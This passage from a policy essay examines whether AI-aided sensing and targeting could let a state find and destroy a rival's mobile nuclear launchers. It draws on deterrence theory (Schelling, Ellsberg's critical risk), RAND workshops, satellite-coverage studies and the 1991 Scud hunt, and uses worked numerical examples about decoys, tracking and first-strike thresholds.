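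Geist calls the tools for doing this "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine several kinds of deception, including false radio signals, tricks against radar and AI-generated fakes. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike.

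A hypothetical example shows how deception could work against good software. A state has 100 mobile launchers and 900 decoys. The attacker's software recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of the decoys for launchers, so it flags 95 launchers and 45 decoys and misses 5 launchers. The defender uses AI to design decoys that fool the software half the time. The software now flags 95 launchers and 450 decoys, so only about one flagged object in six is real. Even with one warhead per flagged object, the attacker would need 545 warheads, almost a third of those the United States has deployed, and would still miss the same 5 launchers. Setting the software to flag weaker matches might catch some of them, but it would also flag more decoys.

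The defender in this example would not know how well its decoys were working, because it could not test them against the attacker's secret software. An attacker may likewise not notice that its search has failed. But partial failure is worse for the attacker, which cannot disarm the defender with software that works only most of the time. The defender may save enough weapons to retaliate even if its decoys fool the attacker only some of the time.

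Researchers have demonstrated part of this idea in the laboratory. Loss cites experiments in which changes too small for a person to notice made a program misidentify an image. He suggests that a defender could also slip false examples into the data an attacker uses for training. These tricks may be much harder to use against a state that compares radar, photographs and intercepted messages, because a decoy would have to be convincing in all three at once. Geist's book includes mathematical models of tracking and concealment, but no test against a major power's sensors has settled which would win.

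Geist also argues that some of the search problems may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no computer could finish it in time. For example, if a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks twice, an hour apart, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the trucks in one picture to those in the other. A computer can find the best match quickly using a known shortcut, but nobody knows a method that always does so for three or more pictures.

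This does not prove that an attacker would fail, because programs often find good approximate answers to such problems, and one extra clue, such as a truck's speed, can rule out most of the possible matches. But a disarming strike can tolerate far fewer mistakes than most uses of tracking, and the defender can move its trucks to make the matching hard. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's claim that the problem is intractable and says he doesn't know if he would go that far. That claim is the most speculative part of the case that retaliation will survive, and the other arguments do not need it.

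### Whether a few surviving weapons are enough

Glaser writes that tens or low hundreds of nuclear weapons could do catastrophic damage, perhaps enough to destroy a society. Few strikes would come close to reducing an arsenal below that level. A strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads would leave about 180, and one that destroyed 90 per cent of China's whole stockpile of 620 would leave 62. To leave China with 10, the attacker would have to destroy more than 98 per cent.

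On this view, once two states can destroy each other's societies, it hardly matters which has more weapons left, and attacking nuclear forces makes little sense. Strategists call the arguments for this view the theory of the nuclear revolution, and Winter-Levy says it is dominant among academics.

Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy says damage limitation has long been American government policy but has less support among academics. Long and Green are among its academic defenders, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also argued for it.

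In its official statements, the Pentagon claims a greater ability to limit damage from weaker enemies than from Russia or China. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which Loss quotes, says missile defences and offensive weapons provide "the basis for significant damage limitation" if deterrence fails, and mentions in particular missile threats from regional states. North Korea is the obvious example. The review does not claim that the United States could do the same in an all-out war with Russia.

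Supporters also think damage limitation could help prevent war. If an American president threatens to use nuclear weapons to defend an ally, the enemy may doubt that he would risk American cities. The threat is more believable if the enemy thinks the United States could first destroy most of the enemy's weapons. Loss cites the political scientist Matthew Kroenig for the related claim that the state with nuclear superiority has an advantage in resolve during a crisis, which conflicts with the theory of the nuclear revolution.

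Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, rejected this reasoning for China. They accepted that the United States had some ability to limit damage from a Chinese attack, but thought China's growing arsenal would erode that ability and that preserving it was technologically infeasible. They also argued that trying to preserve it would not strengthen American deterrence, would worsen relations with China and would make nuclear escalation more likely in a crisis. In a policy brief, Glaser added that the United States could meet its most important needs for deterrence in the region without this ability, while a frightened China would become more prone to accidental or unauthorised launches. In a 2017 exchange, Green and Long replied that damage limitation was more feasible than Glaser and Fetter had claimed and was vital to American strategy.

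The difference between losing two cities and losing twenty matters most to a leader who thinks war is coming anyway. Suppose a president expects to lose 20 cities if the enemy strikes first and 2 if he does. Striking first then gives him lower expected losses if the chance of an enemy strike is above 10 per cent, because 10 per cent of 20 is 2. If he would still lose 15 cities after striking first, the chance would have to be above 75 per cent. This calculation leaves out the people he would kill in the other country and any error in his estimates, and no president could measure the chance of an enemy strike. But it shows how a strike that leaves some enemy weapons intact might still tempt a leader in a crisis. Loss calls the ability to carry out such a strike a "good enough" counterforce capability.

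In peacetime, when q is close to zero, the risk of losing even two cities is a strong reason not to attack. The claim that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter is therefore convincing for an unprovoked attack but much weaker for a pre-emptive one. Better sensors cannot determine how much damage a leader would accept. Winter-Levy calls that a political question and thinks the answer would depend on the stakes and the leader's psychology.

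### The exception for small arsenals

The case is weakest for states with small arsenals. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), expect large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones may become more vulnerable. They name India, North Korea and Pakistan as relying on smaller and less varied forces. They cite Glaser for the judgement about advanced states, so the two works are not independent evidence for it. They don't say how many years "the near term" covers.

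According to Kristensen and Korda, the four nuclear-armed states outside the five recognised powers have only about 510 warheads in total. Loss reports a 2019 estimate that North Korea had up to 60 and could make about seven more each year. Destroying 95 per cent of 60 warheads would leave 3, while destroying the same share of Russia's deployed warheads would leave about 90. North Korea is also small, and its largest launchers can use only some of its roads. It is very unlikely to match American spending on sensors, so Loss expects the balance to shift further towards great powers.

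A nuclear force's vulnerability depends on more than its size. Britain's arsenal is small, but an enemy would have to find a submarine in the open ocean. India and Pakistan have to worry about each other as well as the strongest military powers. Each has far fewer resources than the United States for finding and destroying nuclear forces, but because they are neighbours, missiles would arrive within minutes, leaving less time to respond. SIPRI notes that an attacker would still need enough weapons to destroy hardened and scattered targets, however good its AI became.

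The exception makes damage limitation a more realistic aim against North Korea than against Russia, but an attack would still not be safe, because even one North Korean warhead on an American city would be a catastrophe. Loss warns that the effects might extend beyond North Korea. To keep up with its growing arsenal, the United States would need more sensors, missiles and interceptors, which could also threaten China's forces, whatever Washington said about their purpose.

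## The view that believing in an advantage is dangerous in itself

Deterrence could fail even if Lalwani and Winter-Levy are right that no attacker can destroy every weapon a nuclear power needs for retaliation, because leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its software had found nearly all of a rival's launchers might strike, and a government that feared its rival had reached that conclusion might strike first.

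### Reciprocal fear

This idea predates useful AI. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced it with the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) studies how a small initial chance of attack between nuclear powers might grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side worries that the other will strike first out of fear. Schelling wanted to know whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still become its victims.

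### When striking first looks better than waiting

Let L1 be the loss a leader expects if his country strikes first, and L2 the loss he expects if the rival does. Count peace as no loss, and let p be his estimate of the chance that the rival will attack if he waits. His expected loss from waiting is p × L2, and his expected loss from striking is L1 whatever the rival was planning. He does better by striking if p × L2 is greater than L1, that is, if p is greater than L1/L2.

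Suppose a leader would lose 95 by striking first and 100 by being struck first. The threshold is then 95 per cent, so he would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking made sense. If he thinks a first strike would destroy enough enemy weapons to cut his loss to 60, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. The same rule gives 10 per cent for the president in the earlier example, who would lose 2 cities or 20.

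Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, written at the RAND Corporation, worked out a general version and called the threshold the "critical risk". His numbers stand for how bad a leader considers each outcome, which need not match the number of deaths. A leader who thought a nuclear first strike was a crime would include that in L1. If L1 rose above L2, the threshold would pass 100 per cent, and he would not strike even if he were certain of an attack. Ellsberg thought secure retaliatory forces could have nearly the same effect on a purely calculating enemy. If striking first would save the enemy nothing, he would rather wait even when he was sure of an attack.

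Both losses are estimates, so a false report that lowers L1 from 95 to 60 lowers the threshold just as much as a true one. If a leader believes this report and puts the chance of attack at 70 per cent, he strikes because he expects to lose 60, compared with an average of 70 if he waits, but he actually loses 95.

### How one side's belief frightens the other

Suppose state A builds an AI system to find state B's mobile launchers, and each state starts with an expected loss of 95 if it strikes first (L1) and 100 if it is struck first (L2). If A believes the system works, it expects fewer warheads in reply, and its L1 falls to 60. If B believes the system works, it expects an attack by A to leave it with few weapons and no bargaining power. B's L2 might then rise to 120, which would lower its threshold for striking first from 95 per cent to about 79 per cent (95/120), although B has gained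 no new ability.

| Who believes the system works | Chance of attack above which A strikes | Chance of attack above which B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95% | 95% |
| Only A | 60% | 95% |
| Only B | 95% | 79% |
| Both | 60% | 79% |

These thresholds are the same whether or not the system works. Even if B knows the system is useless, learning that A trusts it gives B reason to think an attack more likely, because A would now strike on a 60 per cent suspicion. B therefore has reason to put its forces on higher alert. When A sees the alert, it raises its own estimate of the chance that B will attack.

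In an invented example, each government in a severe crisis puts the chance of attack at 10 per cent before it considers the other's fear. If every 10 points in one government's estimate add 5 points to the other's, both estimates rise to 20 per cent (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on). If lower thresholds make both governments react more strongly, adding 8.5 points for every 10, the total is about 67 per cent. That is well short of 95 per cent, but high enough for A to attack if it trusts its system. Ellsberg likewise thought the interaction between the two sides' fears mattered most when both thresholds were low.

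The process needs some fear to start with. If two perfectly rational governments with thresholds of 95 per cent knew everything about each other, neither would expect an attack, so there would be no fear to multiply. Ellsberg gave several reasons why some fear remains in practice. Each side may have misjudged the other's calculations, and circumstances may change quickly. The other side may also act on impulse, coordinate badly or lose control of subordinates who can launch.

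He applied the rule to a proposal to put American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The missiles would add little to American retaliation because the Soviet Union could destroy them without warning, but they would add much more to an American first strike. Soviet leaders would therefore have more to fear from waiting, and both sides' thresholds would fall. Submarines and hardened or mobile missiles would raise the Soviet threshold because they could survive an attack and would add little to an American first strike.

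An AI system for finding launchers is more like the European missiles than the submarines. It is most useful before the launchers fire and much less useful afterwards, when many of them are empty. B would have good reason to worry about such a system even if A had bought it only for defence.

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, also applied this kind of comparison to American and Soviet forces, weighing the consequences of striking first against those of waiting and risking an enemy strike. They found no undue instability. But they concluded that cutting the number of weapons would do little to improve stability and might even reduce it, because the types of weapons and how each side based them mattered more than their number.

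### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a leader loses nothing by waiting if no attack comes, but he may be losing a conventional war, his allies or control of his own country. Ellsberg allowed for this. If the leader loses W by waiting even without a nuclear attack, the threshold becomes (L1 − W)/(L2 − W). With W at 30, the threshold for a leader who expects to lose 95 by striking first falls only from 95 to about 93 per cent. For a leader who expects to lose 60, it falls from 60 to about 43 per cent. A conventional defeat is therefore much more dangerous when the losing side believes it could carry out a good first strike.

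Real leaders also have more choices than attacking or waiting. They can disperse their forces, prepare to launch on warning, open talks or give way. Ellsberg meant "wait" to stand for the best alternative to an attack, but the rule doesn't help a leader find that alternative, and some of the options would frighten the rival.

The chance of attack can also jump when a radar operator reports something odd. Ellsberg warned that if the threshold for attacking were low enough, an attack could seem rational on the ambiguous evidence that any warning system occasionally produces. He also said the framework could not capture all the complexities of strategic choice, and called it at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

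### RAND applies the idea to AI

Geist, who later wrote the book on deception discussed above, and Lohn applied this reasoning to AI in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). They drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. The participants, who included AI researchers, nuclear specialists and officials, looked ahead to 2040.

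The first group worked from four scenarios. In one, New START collapses and Russia gains a significant lead in strategic nuclear weapons by the early 2030s. The treaty has since expired, but Russia has not gained that lead. In another scenario, China's arsenal grows to match the American and Russian ones. In a third, Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw, and in the last, a collapsing North Korean regime attacks its neighbours. Participants decided what forces each state would have and looked for uses of AI that might interest its government.

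The participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could make nuclear war more likely, but they disagreed about how. Geist and Lohn sorted the participants' opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought tasks such as telling launchers from decoys would still be too hard for AI in 2040. "Alarmists" thought AI could upset the nuclear balance, and that it would be enough for rivals to believe it worked. "Subversionists" stressed how easily an enemy could fool AI.

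The subversionists' point could help or harm stability, because either side may become confident, rightly or wrongly, that it can fool the other's software. A defender that expects to fool the search software can trust its retaliatory forces again, but an attacker that expects to fool its rival's warning software may decide a first strike is worth trying.

Geist and Lohn suspect that a system that almost works could be more dangerous than one that does. Their example is mobile launchers, which can keep moving while a missile is in flight, so finding one isn't enough to destroy it. Using a model, RAND estimated that destroying one would take three 475-kiloton warheads from submarine missiles with a ten-minute flight time, or five 100-kiloton warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles might be enough, but the attacker would have to fire them from close by.

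An attacker would therefore need to station forces near the rival's territory, and might know where the launchers were for only minutes. Both sides would be under pressure to act quickly. The rival would see the forces arrive and might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them, even if the attacker's search software was too poor for the attack to succeed.

The workshops carefully listed possibilities but did not measure how likely they are. They were small and held in the United States, and Geist and Lohn think their participants were more interested in AI safety than most AI engineers, so the complacent view may be underrepresented. No workshop tested how a leader would behave. The participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. They expected the danger to fall as systems improved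 and users learned the systems' limits.

### Seeking an advantage for bargaining power

A state might want to be able to threaten a rival's nuclear weapons even if it doesn't plan to attack them. Geist and Lohn argue that this ability, or even the rival's suspicion of it, could win concessions in a crisis. A government that isn't sure its missiles would survive has a reason to back down early, perhaps before the stronger state has made any explicit threat.

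The pressure would be much more believable if a leader threatened to use conventional weapons instead of nuclear ones. But Geist and Lohn warn that such a threat could also lead to nuclear war. The threatened state might fire its nuclear weapons before it lost them, retaliate after a failed attack, or use a nuclear weapon by accident in the confusion.

In the example above, A can put pressure on B because B thinks it would be much worse off if A struck first, but that fear also lowers B's threshold for a pre-emptive strike. If B gives way, A gets what it wanted and may conclude that its system was worth the money. If B cares too much about the issue to give way, A has made a pre-emptive strike more likely and may not realise it.

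A's private intention not to attack does little to reduce the danger, since B cannot be sure of it. The system can also be dangerous even if it does not work. Geist and Lohn point to missile defence, where pursuing a technology that wasn't viable still helped to drive an arms race.

In 2015 Russian television showed plans for a nuclear-powered underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that would carry a very large warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably designed it as a last resort for retaliating if American defences stopped its missiles, but it alarmed Western observers, who saw it as a doomsday weapon.

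### AI among other new weapons

Benjamin Zala, a scholar of international politics, thinks analysts cannot judge AI's effect on nuclear stability in isolation. In *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?* (2023), the announcement of a seminar he gave at the Australian National University, he proposed to consider AI alongside the growing importance of non-nuclear weapons that can affect the nuclear balance. He also wanted to distinguish the different risks AI poses and examine how it might make nuclear rivalries more stable. He published an article on the subject in 2024.

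Zala's wider comparison fits the threshold rule. A leader estimates L1 from everything his side could use in a first strike, including accurate conventional missiles, interceptors and cyber weapons. Better search software could change the estimate a great deal for a state that already had weapons to hit what it found, but might hardly change it for a state that did not. A rival making its own estimate would also have to consider all of these capabilities, most of which it could not inspect.

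### Three kinds of escalation

The threshold rule describes a leader who chooses to attack, but belief in an advantage can lead to nuclear use in other ways. SIPRI distinguishes three kinds of escalation. Deliberate escalation is intended by the state. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state's intentional action escalates the conflict unexpectedly, usually by crossing a line that matters to its rival. Accidental escalation results from a mistake or an unauthorised act.

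A leader who strikes because he expects an attack escalates deliberately, even if he acts out of fear. Escalation could be inadvertent if a commander trusts AI targeting enough to attack a missile base he thinks is conventional, when the rival also keeps nuclear missiles there. This risk grows as nuclear and conventional forces share more bases and networks, which is known as entanglement. Accidental escalation becomes more likely if a state that fears for its missiles puts them on higher alert.

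James Johnson, a political scientist whose work SIPRI cites, sees escalation as fundamentally psychological because it depends on how each side understands the other's motives and the situation. Two governments can therefore watch the same AI-guided strike and disagree about whether it has changed the kind of war they are fighting.

Decision-support software gives commanders information and recommendations. According to SIPRI, whose account draws partly on Zala's 2024 article, even if such software leaves people making the decisions, it can take away what they need for good judgement, such as time and an understanding of how the software reached its answer. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers in 2026, similarly argues that AI may already be making people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

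### Would fear make leaders more careful?

Critics can reply that because nuclear war is so frightening, doubt should make leaders hold back. As Zatsepina (2025) recounts in *Waltzing into Uncertainty*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz believed that states would do anything to avoid nuclear conflict, and that fear of the weapons' destructive power kept the peace. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that uncertainty about whether an attack would succeed can deter it, as can the expected punishment. On this view, a leader who hears that an untested AI system has found every enemy missile will think mainly about the chance that it missed some.

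The historical record partly supports the critics. Nuclear powers have gone through frightening crises since 1945, and none has launched a nuclear first strike. But these crises were few, and they cannot show what leaders would do if they believed they had a much better first-strike option than their predecessors did.

The threshold rule also supports part of the objection. If A thinks there is an even chance that its system works, its expected loss from striking first is 77.5, halfway between 60 and 95. Its threshold then rises from 60 to about 78 per cent, so doubt makes A more careful. But if B also thinks there is an even chance that A's system works, B's L2 is 110, halfway between 100 and 120, and its threshold falls from 95 to about 86 per cent, which makes B less willing to wait.

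AI might also remove some of the doubt that keeps leaders careful. Geist and Lohn think better warning systems could prevent false alarms, but a state that believed it could predict its rival's reactions might take risks it would otherwise avoid. Its confidence would be dangerous if the predictions were wrong, and the state might discover the error only in a crisis.

Johnson thinks it is an illusion that nuclear stalemate limits how violent a conflict can get. He argues that small clashes between nuclear powers raise the risk of unintended nuclear use. If he is right, leaders who are determined to avoid nuclear war could still make it more likely by treating minor fighting as safe.

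A leader who would never start a nuclear war may still rely on fast, poorly tested software because he fears losing his missiles. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects governments to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces the more they trust their second strike, though he says it is still early to judge. By his reasoning, those that trust it least are the most likely to take such risks, and they may include states with small arsenals such as North Korea and Pakistan.

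## Can AI find mobile missiles on land?

Russia, China and North Korea have more reason to fear a disarming strike if a rival can find their mobile launchers. To destroy a launcher that has left its base, an attacker must collect images and signals from the right area, pick the launcher out from the other vehicles there, track it as it moves, send its position to a weapon, and hit it before it gets away.

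AI can speed up the analysis of images and signals, and it might predict where a launcher will go next. It could also shorten the time it takes to send a launcher's position to a weapon. But software can't analyse a road that no sensor has covered, so collecting the data depends on satellites and drones, and how soon a weapon can strike depends on how far away it is. Stanley (2006), in a study published by the US military's Air University, recommended combining persistent surveillance with the ability to tell targets apart before striking. AI contributes much more to telling targets apart than to persistent surveillance.

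### How far a launcher can get

Suppose a radar satellite spots a launcher, which then drives off at 40 kilometres an hour. If a warhead arrives 30 minutes later, the launcher may be up to 20 kilometres away, anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the warhead arrives after 6 minutes, a fifth of the time, the launcher can have gone only 4 kilometres, and the area is about 50 square kilometres, a twenty-fifth of the size. The true areas are smaller because these heavy trucks mostly keep to roads.

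The table below uses invented times to show how much of a 30-minute delay AI could remove.

| Step after the satellite takes the image | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Send the image down and find the launcher | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Check the result, decide and pass on the position | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Missile flight | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 30 minutes | 16 minutes |
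| Area where the launcher could be | 1,260 km² | 360 km² |

Even if AI eliminated every delay before the attacker's launch, the mobile launcher could still reach any point in an area of about 140 square kilometres during the missile's flight. To cut the total time to 6 minutes, the attacker would need a weapon much closer to the target, such as a drone already over enemy territory, where air defences could shoot it down.

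Geist and Lohn reported an estimate that an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads per launcher after a ten-minute flight. If the number of warheads grows in proportion to the area they must cover, the attacker would need roughly 27 per launcher after 30 minutes and 8 after 16 minutes. Against China's 130 or so launchers for intercontinental missiles, the 30-minute attack would take about 3,500 warheads, nearly the whole American stockpile. The 16-minute attack would take about 1,000, more than half of those the United States has deployed.

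In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said that AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search, and perhaps the area it has to strike, by orders of magnitude. In this example, faster analysis alone does not achieve that. The software would also have to predict the launcher's route, or the attacker would need weapons that could be retargeted in flight. With such weapons, only the time since the last update would matter, but a sensor would have to keep the launcher in view until shortly before impact.

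An attacker with enough warheads might not need to know exactly where the launchers were. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) questioned whether a proposed American radar system could track China's DF-31 mobile missiles persistently, but concluded that their survival was not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large. Since then the United States has cut its arsenal and China has built more launchers, making such a strike harder.

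### Picking launchers out from other trucks

Suppose a country has 200 launchers and 200,000 similar trucks. If an attacker's software detects 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the trucks, it raises 190 correct alarms and 2,000 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one truck in a thousand.

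Checking each alarm with another sensor would help a great deal. If that sensor had the same error rates as the software and its mistakes were independent, about 180 launchers and 20 trucks would remain on the list, so nine in ten of the remaining alarms would be real. But the attacker would miss about 20 launchers, twice as many as without the second check. The mistakes might not be independent, since a truck that looks like a launcher in one sensor's data may also look like one in the other's.

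In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) describe a Soviet programme of the 1980s to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked exactly like a common articulated truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. They think it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of other trucks on Soviet roads, even in the sharpest satellite images. An attacker would have needed other clues, such as an escort, radio traffic or an odd route.

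Today's launchers are easier to recognise. Winter-Levy points out that China parades many of them through Beijing, so anyone can collect pictures and information about their weight and speed. But pictures of launchers are still rarer than pictures of other vehicles. In the example above, a program that never reported a launcher would classify 99.9 per cent of the vehicles correctly. Loss warns that software trained on such unbalanced data may learn to miss launchers, and that adding artificial pictures of launchers may make it flag ordinary trucks instead.

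He wrote this in 2019, and image-recognition software has improved since. The US military had already used AI to analyse drone video in Project Maven, and Loss cites a 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon programme to find hidden nuclear missiles with AI. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* optimistically describes what followed as constant, almost real-time surveillance of the world using radar, optical images, AI and automated targeting. But frequent images and fast software do not show how many alarms are false, and armed forces have little reason to publish their error rates in detecting nuclear launchers.

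### The Scud hunt

The best-known attempt to destroy mobile missiles took place in Iraq in 1991. Over 43 days, the American-led coalition carried out about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's Scud missile launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed another 20 or so. But the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official American study that Loss quotes, could not confirm that coalition aircraft had destroyed even one. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys, or vehicles such as tanker trucks whose heat and radar signatures matched those of launchers.

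Iraqi crews drove off after firing and used camouflage and other tricks. They stayed hidden even though the coalition faced little opposition in the air. An attacker would have a much harder time flying over Russia or China.

However, sensors in 1991 were much worse than today's. Long and Green give several reasons why the hunt is a poor guide to modern intercontinental missiles, and call it a "distant data point from a technology perspective". Launchers for these missiles are also harder to move discreetly than Scud launchers, because dispersing them produces a lot of visible activity. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, fifteen American intelligence agencies and commands worked together to map likely launch areas, roads and hiding places. But Iraq fired no Scuds in that war, so nobody found out whether the preparation would have worked.

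The aircrews' false reports in 1991 may matter more than the failure itself. A government that relied on those reports would have believed it had destroyed about 80 launchers. In a nuclear war, leaders who made the same mistake might not discover it until the missiles arrived.

### Watching from orbit

Optical satellites take sharp pictures, but they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that land meets both conditions about 30 per cent of the time. They also checked a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. A satellite camera could have seen all four at once for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

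Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar uses the satellite's motion to build a detailed picture of the ground. Moving-target radar finds vehicles by the slight change their motion makes in the echo's frequency. This change is hard to measure from orbit because the satellite travels at about 27,000 kilometres an hour, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected cars moving as slowly as 8 kilometres an hour. A launcher that stops disappears from the moving-target data, and the attacker then has to find it again among many parked trucks.

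In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office assessed several designs for a radar system that could find and track mobile launchers. The most capable had 21 large satellites and would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, plus about the same again to run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Reaching 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing roughly $1 billion. Even then, about 32 of China's 130 launchers would be out of view at a typical moment.

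Radar satellites have since become much smaller and cheaper. By late 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 of them, each weighing 85 kilograms and costing $5–10 million. Each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the Budget Office's satellites would have covered, so matching one large satellite would take about 100 small ones, costing $500 million to $1 billion. The saving is modest, but the small satellites can return to the same place far more often. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. AI could make that more affordable if Pimpale is right about how far it will cut the cost of hardware.

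In early 2026, the US military was still planning to track moving vehicles from space. At a February panel, recorded in AFA's *Moving Target Indications from Space* (2026), retired Air Force colonel Jennifer Reeves said satellites would "soon" help track targets on the ground and in the air if all went to plan. The U.S. Space Force has a programme to track aircraft from orbit, but aircraft move much faster than trucks.

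States also want these tools for conventional war. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, warns that the effort to find mobile missiles is affecting nuclear forces too. Satellites a state bought to find conventional launchers could give it a growing ability to attack nuclear ones.

### How much coverage is enough

For North Korea, Lieber and Press calculated that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of the roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Adding eight drones, four of them inside North Korean airspace, would give persistent coverage of about 97 per cent. Even with 50 satellite passes a day, the gap between passes would average 29 minutes, long enough for a launcher to drive about 19 kilometres. Persistent coverage therefore depends on the drones, and North Korea would try to shoot down the four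 in its airspace.

Loss objects that this calculation covers only whether sensors observe the launchers. Lieber and Press assume that the attacker will recognise every launcher its sensors observe, so the 97 per cent is an upper limit on the share it could identify. AI could bring the real figure closer to that limit, but it cannot raise the limit. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, so satellites would have to image far more road on each pass, and drones would have to fly much deeper into defended airspace.

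*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined whether radar satellites could track mobile launchers, what this would cost and how easily a defender could prevent it. MacDonald, a nuclear engineer now at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, designed several groups of satellites and ran many randomised simulations to see how often they detected launchers. He then modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position would grow and worked out how to cover the area where it could be with warheads. Using data on real nuclear forces, he simulated attacks on an equal power and on a weaker one.

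He found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Cheaper satellites might now reduce that cost, but his main objection would remain. He found that a defender could defeat the satellites with countermeasures that were cheap or already available, so he thought it unlikely that current or future radar satellites would seriously threaten mobile missiles.

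MacDonald later extended the analysis to several kinds of sensors working together. In CISAC's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), a Stanford University seminar announcement, he argued that other scholars had greatly underestimated how hard tracking is because they implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly. In his view, simple changes in how crews operate can easily protect launchers today, and technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future.

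### Moving when nobody is looking

The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example* argues that regular gaps in coverage lasting tens of minutes would repeatedly let launchers move tens of kilometres undetected. The foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* adds that a sensible defender would move its launchers mainly during those gaps, so the attacker's uncertainty about their location would keep growing. Both documents are sample applications for research funding and don't report results, but a simple calculation supports their arguments.

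A crew could hide its launcher in a tunnel whenever a satellite can see the road, and drive for ten minutes in each gap. After three gaps, the launcher could be up to 20 kilometres from where the attacker last saw it, anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres, even if satellites had watched the region for most of the day. Crews can plan these moves because satellites follow predictable orbits. Hiding this way becomes much harder if thousands of satellites shorten the gaps to a minute or two, or if the attacker already knows where the tunnels are.

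Missile crews can move their launchers at night or under cloud, but this hides them only from optical cameras. Netting over a road also blocks cameras, and it can stop radar if it contains a metal mesh with openings much smaller than the radar's wavelength, which is about three centimetres for many imaging satellites. The netting doesn't have to cover every road, because if several launchers drive under a long stretch of it, the attacker can no longer be sure which one comes out where.

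The defender can use decoy radio transmitters as well as decoy launchers. Satellites can locate a launcher or command post from its transmissions, but Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one and use AI to make their signals convincing. Crews could also send very short bursts, or use land lines instead of radio.

In a crisis, the defender could attack the satellites and move its launchers through the resulting gaps in coverage. Burdette (2025), writing about how well American satellites would withstand a Chinese attack, reports the conventional wisdom that the attacker has an overwhelming advantage. Fetter and Sankaran are more optimistic about large groups of small satellites, since the owner could launch replacements. But their example is Starlink, a communications network with thousands of satellites, and the radar satellite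 fleets of 2024 were far smaller. Attacking satellites would also be very provocative, because the other side might think a disarming strike had begun.

All these measures work better when the defender has practised them. MacDonald's criticism of other scholars is fair for a well-run force, but some crews may be badly trained, short of fuel or slow to receive orders. A launcher that never leaves its garrison gains nothing from tunnels and netting elsewhere. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites able to detect preparations to disperse could make it seem possible to strike before the launchers leave. Software can watch a limited number of known bases for unusual activity much more easily than it can search a whole country's roads. A defender might respond by dispersing its launchers early in a crisis, but its rival could mistake that for preparation to attack.

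MacDonald's case is strongest for Russia and China once their launchers have dispersed. Pimpale thinks satellites and AI could still locate most launchers then, though he accepts that defenders can build countermeasures. The case is weaker for a small, poor state such as North Korea, where a rival might find a large share of the launchers, though probably not all.

### What a useful test would measure

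A government could test its system by having one team hide launchers, or vehicles that resemble them, and another search for them. The searchers would have to give the current position of every launcher at a time they did not choose. Umpires would count the launchers they missed and the ordinary trucks they mistook for launchers. The hiding team would have to use netting, decoys and gaps in coverage as well as it could, and the searchers' software should not have been trained on the same vehicles and landscape.

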